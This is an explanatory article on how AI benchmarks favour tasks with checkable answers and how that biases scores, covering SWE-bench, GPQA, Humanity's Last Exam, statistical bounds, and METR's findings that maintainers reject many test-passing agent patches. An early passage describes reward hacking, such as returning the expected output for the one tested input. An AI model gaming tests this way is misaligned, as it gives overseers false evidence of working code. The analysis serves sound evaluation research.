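# Selection Bias Toward Verifiable Tasks in AI Evaluation

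## Why evaluations are built from tasks with checkable answers

Selection bias toward verifiable tasks can distort tests of artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers build most of these tests from work such as code, mathematics and exam questions, which can be checked by an agreed procedure at acceptable cost. Readers then take the scores as a guide to how the systems will do on other work, including work without an answer sheet.

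A bug fix is easier to check than advice about whether to start a project. Suppose a programmer asks an AI system to repair a function that crashes when it receives the expression (2*x)/(x-1). A short test can call the function on that expression and compare the output with the right one, and nobody who accepts the test will dispute the result. Now suppose the programmer asks whether the team should start a certain project. Good advice depends on the budget, what customers want and what else the team could be doing, and competent advisers would disagree. The advice to go ahead may have been sound even if the project fails, and if the team declines, nobody learns how the project would have gone.

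The crashing function is a real case from SWE-bench, a benchmark made of bug reports from open-source software. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition in which the tasks and the scoring rule together represent some phenomenon that the builders want to measure, such as mathematical reasoning. The systems under test are mostly language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text. An agent is a language model that also acts by opening files, running commands and responding to the results over many steps.

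To score either, a tester needs a ground truth, meaning an answer or outcome that people accept as correct. An automated grader checks the output against this ground truth without human judgment. Examples include unit tests, which are small programs developers use to check their code, and scripts that match answers against a key. When no program can make the comparison, testers use a human expert or a model judge, which is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models.

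Automated graders are also used in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts a task many times and receives a reward whenever the grader accepts its output. This training makes the approaches that led to accepted outputs more frequent.

### What makes a task checkable

Checking an answer can take far less effort than finding one. Jason Wei gives sudoku as an example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), since filling the grid takes many trials but checking a completed grid is trivial. For other tasks, checking takes as much effort as solving. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, for instance, means adding them again. Checking can also be harder. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes one sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

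Wei names five properties that make a task easy to train on: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely matches the solution's quality, and the check can rank solutions by how good they are. Most benchmarks lack the last property, as Wei concedes, and average many pass-or-fail results instead.

For evaluation, a slightly different list is more useful: agreement on the answer, cost, speed, noise and resistance to gaming. Noise is the grader's error on honest attempts, and it can have trivial causes. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) mentions rule-based checkers that fail to treat "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as the same answer. Gaming is absent from Wei's list but should be listed separately from noise, because a grader can be accurate on honest attempts and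 still be easy to fool. If the only test input is the expression (2*x)/(x-1), a program can pass by returning the expected output for that input, even if it crashes on every other. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for getting a high score by satisfying the grader without doing the intended task.

A task can have some of these properties without the others. People might agree on what would count as evidence for a diet and still wait years for it. A panel of specialists might reach a verdict in an afternoon but be too expensive for most research groups to hire twice. Verifiability is therefore a matter of degree, and builders can increase it by doing work in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key for a competition problem and a set of test cases with ample coverage, both of which make a slow check fast for everyone who uses them later.

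Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Andrej Karpathy made a similar claim in a November 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025): a model can practise a task if the environment can be reset, allows many attempts and rewards them. Both writers generalise from experience, and neither offers measurements. If they are right, developers train models on the same sort of task that testers use, and benchmarks of checkable tasks test models where training works best. Wei adds that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four of the five conditions, and that one that failed them would struggle to become popular.

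### Task selection, criterion narrowing and ambiguity removal

A benchmark builder who wanted to include the question about starting the project would find it simplest to leave it out. This is task selection, the omission of whole tasks because nobody can check their results. It need not be deliberate. Wei, in *Successful language model evals* (2024), recalls that language models became good at summarisation and translation faster than researchers could develop good tests for them, "and so we stopped measuring those tasks".

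The builder could instead use criterion narrowing, which means keeping the question but scoring only the part of the answer that a program can check, such as whether the cost estimates add up. Bad advice would then get full marks if its arithmetic was correct.

The builder could also rewrite the question to specify a budget, a deadline and a sales forecast. The task is then to find the choice with the higher expected profit, which can be checked against an answer key. Rewriting unclear tasks in this way, or discarding those that can't be rewritten, is called ambiguity removal. The hard part of the original request was deciding what matters and what to assume, and the person who wrote the question has now done that instead of the AI system.

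The three terms are kept separate because a score goes wrong differently in each case. Task selection can leave a score accurate for the tasks in the benchmark but uninformative about most others. Criterion narrowing can make the score misleading even for the tasks in the benchmark, since work that passes may be poor in ways the grader doesn't check. Ambiguity removal prevents the benchmark from testing whether a model notices an unclear request and either asks about it or chooses a sensible reading.

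### The entry rules of three benchmarks

GPQA, a benchmark by David Rein and colleagues, has 448 four-option questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the figures in its appendix on datasets. Skilled non-experts reached 34% accuracy, although they had unrestricted web access and spent more than half an hour on average. People with or working toward doctorates in the field reached 65%, or 74% after discounting questions that the experts later identified as flawed. GPQA Diamond, the subset that has become a standard test, contains 198 questions, or 44% of the total. A question qualified for this subset only if both expert annotators answered it correctly and most non-experts answered it wrongly.

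Agreement between experts serves here as the evidence that a right answer exists. Requiring agreement removes flawed questions, as it should. It also removes questions on which two competent scientists disagree for good reasons, and questions that were too hard for one of them. Disagreement alone does not show which of these reasons applies.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, contains 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest require a short answer that a grader can match against the key. Under the written instructions to reviewers, requests such as "Give a proof of..." or "Explain why..." usually score zero, meaning they should be discarded, on the ground that "we cannot evaluate them properly". Questions about morality also score zero.

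To remove ambiguity from the exam, a first round of reviewers helped contributors make their questions closed-ended. Questions about law were allowed if the text specified a date, such as "as of 2024", and for philosophy or psychology the reviewers usually looked for a reference to a book, paper or standard theory in the explanation of the answer. In scoring, a model judge extracts the final answer and checks only whether it matches the key, so the reasoning earns no credit. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* points out that the exam's main metric also gives no credit for "I don't know", and that SWE-bench likewise gives a wrong patch and an admission of uncertainty the same score. On the exam, however, models must also state their confidence, and how well it matches their accuracy is reported separately.

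Even with rules this strict, some answers in the key are wrong or disputable. After two rounds of auditing, *Humanity's Last Exam* estimates that experts disagree with the key on 15.4% of the public questions. On a subset in biology, chemistry and health, the figure is about 18%, and it would rise to 25% if a single dissenting expert were enough to flag a question. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 of the exam's physics questions, in which 16 reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. For example, one question about metal fatigue requires a value for the maximum number of loading cycles. The key is based on ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that uses it gets no marks.

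SWE-bench takes its tasks from bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. It uses only reports whose eventual repair came with unit tests, because those tests grade the agent's work. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains the procedure. An agent receives the text of the report and the code, but not the tests. After it edits the code, tests that failed before the original repair check that the problem is fixed, and tests that passed both before and after that repair check that nothing else has broken. The agent succeeds only if both groups of tests pass.

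Grading with a hidden test works well for the crash on (2*x)/(x-1), but badly for a report in which a user observed that a setting called "copy" had no effect and asked whether they were missing something. The hidden test checked for a warning that the setting was obsolete, in the exact words the project's developers had chosen in a discussion the agent could not read, so a correct repair would almost certainly fail.

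To remove such cases, OpenAI hired 93 developers to examine 1,699 of the benchmark's problems. Three developers independently rated each problem from 0 to 3 for how vague the report was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed any problem that received a rating of 2 or more from at least one of them.

| Outcome of the screening | Share of the 1,699 problems |
|---|---|
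| Report too vague | 38.3% |
| Tests may reject valid solutions | 61.1% |
| Removed for either reason or another fault | 68.3% |

OpenAI took as many of the longest tasks as it could from the remainder, then added others at random to reach 500. It named this set SWE-bench Verified. The percentages imply that the two main faults overlap heavily, with at least four in five of the vague reports also having unfair tests. This makes sense because a test written for one reading of a vague report will fail solutions based on other readings.

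Removing unfair tests reduces grader noise and loses nothing worth keeping. Removing vague reports has a drawback. A developer on a working project could reply to a vague report with questions, but an agent in this benchmark cannot. Removing such reports therefore makes the test fairer to the agent, but it also removes the cases where asking would have been the right thing to do. OpenAI filtered the benchmark to stop it from underestimating what models could do, and described the filter as probably overzealous. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* later acknowledged that some faults had remained.

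### How common each scoring method is

Three famous benchmarks might not be typical. Bean and colleagues searched six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing and reviewed 445 benchmarks from papers published between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine specialists coded what each benchmark was meant to measure and how it was scored.

| Scoring method | Benchmarks using it at least in part | Benchmarks using nothing else |
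|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a key | 81.3% | 40.7% |
| Partial credit against an exact answer | 20.9% | 0.9% |
| Model judge | 17.1% | 3.1% |
| Human ratings | 13.0% | 1.8% |

Exact matching dominates, which supports Wei's impression. Although 46.4% of the benchmarks ask for free responses at least part of the time, at most 30.1% use model judges or human raters. So at least 16% ask for free responses without having a person or a model judge them. Some of these probably run the response as code, but the figure suggests that criterion narrowing is routine. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks use complete real-world tasks, and the example Bean and colleagues give, writing a correct database query from a plain-language request, is also easy to check.

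The counts have some limitations. Two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and the search ended before the recent wave of agent benchmarks. The search also covered academic publications, which may differ from what companies run privately. These limitations seem unlikely to overturn a gap as wide as 40.7% to 3.1%.

### The case for checkable tasks

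Benchmark builders have good reasons to use tasks with checkable answers. Anyone with the questions and answer key can rerun an exact-match benchmark and score the same outputs identically, which matters a great deal when the company reporting a score is also selling the model. These tests are also inexpensive, so researchers can run them repeatedly while a model is still in training. Wei attributes the limited uptake of BIG-Bench, a large and informative collection of tasks, to how laborious it was to run.

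Grades must also be hard to dispute. In Wei's experience, a researcher who checks why a model lost a mark and disagrees with the grade will dismiss the whole benchmark. Wei stopped using one popular question set once GPT-4 was good enough that, when its answer differed from the key, the key was wrong more often than the model.

Selch, Hou and colleagues (2025) considered open answers for *PRISMM-Bench* but chose checkable ones. They collected 384 inconsistencies that reviewers had spotted in scientific papers, such as a figure that contradicts the text, to test whether models could find them too. They grant that open answers would be closer to real reviewing, so they had eight models describe the inconsistencies freely and three model judges rate each description from 1 to 5 against the actual inconsistency.

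Selch and colleagues settled on multiple choice after the judges disagreed about how to rank the models. One judge ranked a small model fourth, while the other two ranked it seventh. With the relevant excerpt of the paper in view, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each ranked its own answers above the other's. GPT-5 could also rate the same answer differently on different occasions. However, every judge put Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 in the top two places. The judges might have been good enough to tell strong models from weak ones, but their disagreements were a problem for the finer comparisons involved in a ranking.

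In a pilot of the multiple-choice format, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the right option 57.6% of the time without seeing any of the paper, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. It apparently relied on cues such as the length and phrasing of the options. Rewriting the options in a uniform, structured format cut its score to 34.0%. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but the task is still narrower than reviewing, because reviewers have to find faults themselves rather than pick the real one from four candidates.

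The case for using tasks with checkable answers may be weakening as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark appeared, while Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* now lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, which leaves little room to tell the best models apart. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes a benchmark recipe that it calls obsolete, with four ingredients: text-only tasks, short tasks, tasks at which human experts still beat models, and easy grading. It recommends giving up at least one of them. A benchmark can do this and keep easy grading, for example by using unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a program can verify. But Epoch AI also urges researchers to "bite the bullet" on outputs that are hard to grade, and accepts that such benchmarks will take more time and money to create.

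## How leaving out uncheckable tasks distorts a score

When a benchmark builder leaves whole tasks out, a few lines of algebra give the size of the error. Suppose a model attempts a large collection of tasks, and a well-informed judge with unlimited time could score each attempt from 0 to 1. Where competent judges would disagree, take the average of their scores. Let p be the share of tasks that testers can check, m1 the model's mean score on those tasks, and m0 its mean score on the others. The benchmark reports m1, but the mean over the whole collection is

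true mean = p × m1 + (1 − p) × m0

Subtracting this from the reported score gives the bias:

bias = m1 − true mean = (1 − p) × (m1 − m0)

If testers can check 40% of the tasks, and the model averages 0.8 on those and 0.5 on the others, the true mean is 0.32 + 0.30 = 0.62. A benchmark that includes only the checkable tasks gives a score of 0.80, which is 0.18 too high. This error equals the share of tasks left out times the gap in average score (0.6 × 0.3), so a benchmark that omits 90% of the tasks is still accurate if the model does equally well on both groups.

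The same bias equals Cov(score, verifiable)/p, where "verifiable" is 1 for a checkable task and 0 otherwise. The covariance is the mean of the product minus the product of the means. In the example it is 0.32 − 0.62 × 0.4 = 0.072, and dividing by 0.4 gives 0.18 again. When verifiability is a matter of degree, so that each task has some chance of getting into the benchmark, the expected bias is roughly the covariance between score and that chance, divided by the average chance.

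The share p depends on whose work the score should describe. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) draws on software engineering's operational profile, a record of how often each kind of demand comes up in actual use. The bias in the example falls to 0.06 for a programmer whose requests are 80% checkable and rises to 0.24 for a manager whose requests are 20% checkable, although both read the same leaderboard.

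### Trends and rankings

The bias distorts a trend when models improve faster on checkable tasks than on uncheckable ones. A constant bias would cancel out when a reader compared two years. Suppose m1 rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while m0 rises from 0.4 to 0.5. The benchmark shows a gain of 0.30, but the true mean rises from 0.44 to 0.62, a gain of 0.18, so two-fifths of the reported improvement comes from leaving out uncheckable tasks. Wei's verifier's law would produce this pattern, though how closely the two means move together is an empirical question.

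Leaving tasks out can also reverse the order of two models:

| | Checkable tasks (40%) | Other tasks (60%) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Model B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

Model A leads by 0.10 on the benchmark but trails by 0.05 overall. The ranking reverses like this whenever Model B's lead on the unchecked tasks exceeds A's lead on the checked ones multiplied by p/(1 − p). That ratio is two-thirds here, so B needed a lead of only about 0.07 on the unchecked tasks.

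Rankings on real benchmarks depend on which tasks are included. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) tested how well a subset of a benchmark's tasks preserves the ranking of agents, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Random subsets preserved the ranking fairly well on average, but the worst scored 0.54 on Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, and −0.19 on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. Subsets of medium-difficulty tasks were more reliable and never scored below 0.56. Chance probably explains much of the change in rankings, since all the omitted tasks were checkable and the subsets were small. But chance errors average out over repeated draws, whereas selection by checkability omits the same kinds of task every time.

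*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used an AI agent to look for faults in 168 benchmarks. It found critical faults, such as ambiguous wording or a wrong answer in the key, in more than a quarter of the tasks. Dropping the faulty tasks changed the models' ranking and raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests command-line work. As with OpenAI's screening of SWE-bench, some of that rise corrects unfair grading and some may come from removing realistically vague requests, but the totals don't separate the two.

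### What reweighting can and cannot repair

Pollsters who reach too few young people can give each young respondent more weight. Benchmark builders with too many coding tasks and too few law tasks can likewise give each law task more weight, provided they have some of each.

*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) used weighting to correct for uneven sampling. The researchers compared an automatic judge of images with human annotators on 168 images, seven from every combination of experimental condition and automatic score. This sample counted rare combinations as much as common ones, so they weighted each image by the inverse of its chance of selection. Without the weights, their estimate of the judge's bias in one condition would have been off by more than 0.38, on a scale where the four annotators' average labels ranged from 0.82 to 1.26. The correction was possible because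 every combination had a known chance of selection above zero.

A kind of task that nobody scores has a selection chance of zero, so its weight, one divided by that chance, is undefined. More data on other tasks can't fix this. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, explains that if a kind of case never appears in the data, changing its outcomes leaves the data unchanged. Two theories can make the same predictions for every observed case and completely different ones for the unobserved cases, and we can choose between them only by judging their plausibility or collecting new observations.

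Assuming that similar tasks get similar scores does not help much, because the assumption gives no way to measure similarity. For example, checking a project's budget resembles advising on whether to start the project, but a model's score on checking budgets can't show whether the two tasks are similar enough for that score to apply to the advice.

A benchmark builder might sort tasks into broad kinds, so that every kind includes some checkable tasks. Writing, for example, could be represented by tasks such as keeping to a word limit. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on two conditions to recover a single answer from partly observed outcomes. Every group of cases with the same recorded features must have some chance of being observed, and within each group that chance must be unrelated to the outcome. Broad categories satisfy the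 first condition but make the second less likely to hold. A model that keeps to word limits may still write dull essays, so weighting the word-limit tasks more heavily gives more influence to a score that doesn't measure essay quality.

### Worst-case bounds

If no correction is credible, we can still calculate a range that must contain the true mean. Manski (1989), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, showed that knowing the limits of an outcome is enough to bound its average. In the running example, the checkable tasks contribute 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to the true mean. The true mean would be 0.32 if the model scored 0 on every other task, and 0.92 if it scored 1 on all of them.

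The width of this interval, 0.60, equals the share of tasks that nobody checks. Testing the model on more checkable tasks would not narrow it, even with an unlimited number of them. Manski calls this kind of limit an identification problem.

The bounds are wider still for trends. When the reported score rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the true change could be anything from a loss of 0.48 to a gain of 0.72. A reported gain of 0.30 guarantees a true gain only if checkable tasks make up more than 77% of the work.

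The bounds are wider than a sensible estimate would be, because they allow a model that averages 0.8 on checkable tasks to score zero on everything else, which nobody seriously expects. They are useful because they show how much of any narrower claim comes from assumptions. If we assume that the model does no better on unchecked tasks than on checked ones, the upper limit falls from 0.92 to 0.80. If we instead assume that m0 lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the range becomes 0.50 to 0.74.

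The method needs a score with known limits. If the score were the money a piece of work earns, which has no fixed maximum, the checked tasks would put no upper limit on the average. The median is easier to bound. Manski shows that the data limit it on both sides if they cover more than half of the cases, but at p = 0.4 they cover less than half.

### The same problem in economics, medicine and the courts

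Economists encountered this problem in wage data. A survey records wages only for people who work, so if people who could earn little are more likely to stay at home, the recorded average overstates the average that everyone could earn. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treated the bias as a missing variable and applied the idea to women's labour supply. His method uses one equation to predict whether a case enters the data and another to predict its outcome. If unrecorded influences on entry and outcome are correlated, a regression on the observed cases omits a variable. The method estimates that variable from the first equation and adds it to the second.

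The most widely used version of Heckman's correction assumes that both equations are linear, and that the unrecorded influences follow a joint normal distribution and are independent of the recorded features. Manski cites several articles from 1979 to 1983 that found the estimates sensitive to these assumptions. In a benchmark, an unrecorded influence might be how clearly someone wrote the request, since clarity helps both the grader and the model. Using the correction would then mean relying on an assumed normal distribution to describe tasks that nobody has scored. The correction is more convincing when some feature affects whether a task gets a grader but not how well the model does on it. The testing budget of the group that collected the task might be such a feature, although well-funded groups could also collect different kinds of tasks.

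Medical researchers call their version verification bias. Doctors usually confirm a disease with an invasive test such as a biopsy, and they seldom order one for patients whose first result looks normal. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with 500 imaginary patients who have a scan for cancer:

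| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Cancers expected among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%, and gave a normal result to 35 of 60 healthy people, or 58%. For each scan result, the correction applies the cancer rate among biopsied patients to everyone with that result. This gives 117 expected cancers, of which the scan detects 57%. It gives a normal result to 350 of 383 healthy people, or 91%. The uncorrected figures therefore greatly overstated the share of cancers the scan detects.

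The correction assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. If doctors also relied on other recorded tests, analysts can group patients by all the results, as *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* does with three screening tests, but they cannot account this way for impressions that doctors never wrote down.

Even when the assumption holds, the result can depend on very few patients. If biopsies had found one cancer instead of five among the 40 patients with normal scans, the corrected detection rate would be 87% rather than 57%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10% had the definitive test. The corrected estimates of the screening test's accuracy were about as imprecise as those from a study of 100 people who all had the definitive test. A benchmark builder who paid experts to score a handful of open-ended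 tasks, and used those scores to represent 60% of all work, would have the same problem.

Medical researchers often overlooked the bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major journals. In another review, of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, 26% had the bias without their authors recognising it.

Some decisions determine whether anyone sees the outcome. A court learns whether a defendant will break the terms of bail only if a judge releases the defendant. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same pattern at a company that made small loans. When a human officer approved a loan that an AI system would have refused, the repayment record showed whether the refusal would have been right. When the officer refused a loan that the system would have approved, there was no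 repayment record to check. The same problem affects advice about whether to start a project, because the outcome can be seen only if the project goes ahead.

The problem's standard name, selective labels, comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017). Their remedy, contraction, uses differences in how readily judges release defendants. An analyst starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judge, because their outcomes are on record. The algorithm then picks the riskiest of them to detain until its release rate matches a stricter judge's, and the analyst compares how often the defendants released by the algorithm and by that judge fail. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), the comparison relies on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random and on judges differing in leniency.

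Contraction provides no evidence about defendants whom every judge would detain. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections for selective labels often fail even when the records contain everything the experts knew. If all experts refuse the same sort of case, there are no outcomes to reweight. D'Amour explains that if an AI system has never made live decisions, analysts can only bound its performance relative to the human decision-makers. With one group of human decision-makers, the width of the bound is proportional to the share of cases that the humans refused and the system would have approved. As with Manski's interval, the uncertainty comes from cases whose outcomes were never observed.

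Benchmark builders also differ in how strictly they require tasks to be checkable, so a lenient builder may have scored tasks that a strict one left out. Comparing their benchmarks could show how strictness affects a score, but it would not cover tasks that no builder can check.

### When the bias is zero or negative

The bias is zero if the model does equally well on checkable and uncheckable tasks, and negative if it does worse on the checkable ones. Benchmark builders can sometimes test for a difference. *RealSWE* (2026) selected 381 of 1,229 coding tasks because they contained all the information its design required, and compared them with the 848 it left out. The selected tasks were not easier, did not need smaller edits and did not come from a narrower range of projects. This comparison was possible because even the excluded tasks had graders, so builders who leave tasks out because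 they lack a grader cannot do the same.

Many benchmarks also select for difficulty, which pushes scores down. *Humanity's Last Exam*, for example, left out every question that a leading model answered correctly in pre-testing (University of Sydney, *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam*, 2026). Early scores were 2.7% for GPT-4o and about 8% for o1, then OpenAI's most powerful model.

Suppose the builder in the running example keeps only the harder checkable tasks, on which the model averages 0.2. The reported score is then 0.42 below the true mean of 0.62. Choosing checkable tasks still adds 0.18, but choosing the harder ones among them subtracts 0.60.

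A difficulty filter can also make progress look faster than it is, because questions chosen because models fail them leave more room for improvement than questions models already answer. The top score on *Humanity's Last Exam* rose from 8.3% at launch to 48.4% in February 2026, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). This 40-point rise reflects real progress on hard questions with short answers. It does not mean that scores on all academic questions rose as much, since models had fewer than 40 points left to gain on most of the easier ones.

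Selecting questions that models fail can produce a hard test even from questions people find easy. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, collected simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The question also had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise and surprising for a leading model to fail. The final benchmark has 544 questions in groups of four close variants.

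The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure that requires consistent success across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. Because at least one model had failed each of the starting questions, these figures probably understate how well the best models do on simple questions in general. Kelly and colleagues wanted to find the lowest level of reliability, so a sample of failures suited their purpose. They also restricted the test to text answers that could be graded objectively, so the results are little evidence of how well models give advice or write essays, even when the request is simple.

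A benchmark can select tasks for both checkability and difficulty. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a set of design rules, tells builders to reject tasks with subjective grading, such as a request to make a game more fun, and to keep only hard tasks. Other filters remove hard tasks instead. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) prepared tasks for a command-line agent and discarded those that a strong model could not solve within a set number of attempts. This is a reasonable way to remove broken tasks, but it also removes sound ones that are too hard. A reader who knows only that a benchmark's tasks are checkable therefore can't tell whether its score overstates or understates how well a model does ordinary work.

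### Tasks with several right answers

A benchmark builder could try to remove the bias by adding the missing tasks and scoring each against a single reference answer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) examines what happens when some of those tasks have several legitimate answers. It starts from a "reliability ceiling", the fraction of the uncertainty about the reference answer that the prompt resolves. The ceiling is 1 for a sum, because the prompt determines the answer, and below 1 for a story, because many stories would satisfy the request.

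Majumdar's Proposition 3 concerns a group of models tested on tasks whose ceiling is below 1. A grader gives credit only for an exact match with a reference drawn at random from the legitimate answers, and every model has some chance of matching on every task. If the testers run the benchmark twice, with fresh references, the correlation between the models' scores in the two runs must be less than 1. Each score is the model's underlying average plus noise, so the correlation equals

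variance between models / (variance between models + variance of the noise)

The noise can't be zero, because even a model that always gives a legitimate answer will sometimes fail to match the reference.

This matters less when there are more tasks. Suppose each task has two equally good answers and every model matches the reference about half the time. With 100 tasks, the noise in a model's score has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the underlying averages also have a standard deviation of 0.05 across models, the correlation between runs is only 0.5, and many rankings will change. With 2,500 tasks, the noise falls to 0.01 and the correlation rises to 0.96.

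Majumdar concludes that a leaderboard is misleading if it averages tasks with different ceilings, because strong results on tasks with one right answer can hide noisy rankings on the others. But the proposition proves only that the correlation is below 1, not that it is far below, and large benchmarks can make the noise small. Tasks with one right answer also produce noise when models vary their answers between attempts. Tasks with several right answers differ in that even a flawless, perfectly consistent model would get an unstable score.

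Most benchmarks also keep the same answer key from one run to the next, so the noise becomes a fixed error that favours whichever models share the key's preferences. On the metal-fatigue question from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a model that uses the standard value missing from the key loses the mark every time. The ranking looks stable, and repeating the test would not reveal the mistake. The level of the score is wrong as well. If a task has two good answers and the key lists only one, a model that always gives a good answer may average only 0.5, so the builder has replaced an unknown m0 with an underestimate.

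Majumdar recommends listing several acceptable answers for each task. This works if the acceptable answers are the same for everyone, as they are for the two standard values in the fatigue question. But Majumdar also proves that when what counts as acceptable depends on the reader, and the prompt doesn't say who the reader is, any fixed checker will sometimes accept work that a particular reader would reject, or reject work that the reader would accept.

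## Coding: what passing the tests leaves out

Criterion narrowing is easier to measure in coding than in most fields because software projects already have people who decide whether a change is good enough to use. Researchers can compare those decisions with the test results.

An open-source project keeps its code in a repository, a shared store that also records past versions. Anyone can propose a change by submitting a pull request. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reviews the change and either merges it into the main code or asks for improvements. Developers who fix a bug usually submit unit tests with the fix, to show that it works and to catch the bug if it returns. SWE-bench hides these tests from the agent and uses them to grade its work automatically.

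METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes a task in its *Research Update* where an agent must write a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji. The task's 26 test cases call the function on short strings and compare the results with the correct ones. For example, cutting "hello" from position 0 to position 3 should give "hel". These tests would catch a function that returned half an emoji, but they can't show whether the agent documented the function, wrote its own tests or left code that other developers can follow.

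### How maintainers judge changes that pass

METR published that study in August 2025. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early that year, attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 changes holistically and found none good enough to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or substandard documentation. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four.

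The study was small, and its reviewers were not maintainers of the projects. METR also warned that it chose only issues whose original fix came with good tests, and that such issues may be more clearly defined than most.

In March 2026 METR published a larger study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers came from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench, and the changes covered 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The changes came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nearly all the changes had passed the tests, and METR counted any that failed as ones the maintainers would have rejected.

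The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, as usual, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each one. METR concedes that some could probably guess. The usual automatic checks were unavailable, so METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

Reviewers can be inconsistent or unusually strict, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged in the past. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Most of the rejected ones can't have been far off, because the maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. METR used the 68% to put the agents' results on a fairer scale:

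normalised score = share of changes accepted / 0.68

Dividing by 0.68 gives a model whose changes are accepted 34% of the time a normalised score of 50%. This assumes that maintainers reject sound AI-written changes as often as they reject sound human ones. Test scores need no adjustment because all the human changes pass the tests.

On this scale, the agents scored 24.2 percentage points higher on the tests than in the maintainers' reviews, with a standard error of 2.7. Without normalisation, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and satisfied the maintainers on about 23%, or 33% after normalisation. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass.

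The standard error does not include the uncertainty in the 68%, which comes from only 47 changes. From sampling error alone, the true acceptance rate for human changes could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. The gap would be about 16 points at the low end and about 30 at the high end, so there is a gap throughout that range.

METR repeated the comparison in several ways:

| Data used | Test score minus maintainer score, in points (standard error) | Extra yearly gain in test scores, in points (standard error) |
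|---|---|---|
| All changes, normalised | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All changes, not normalised | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Only models that led the field at release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The gap in scores is large in every row. Even when METR counted any change that was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, scores were roughly half the test scores. The gap also affects estimates of a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' verdicts.

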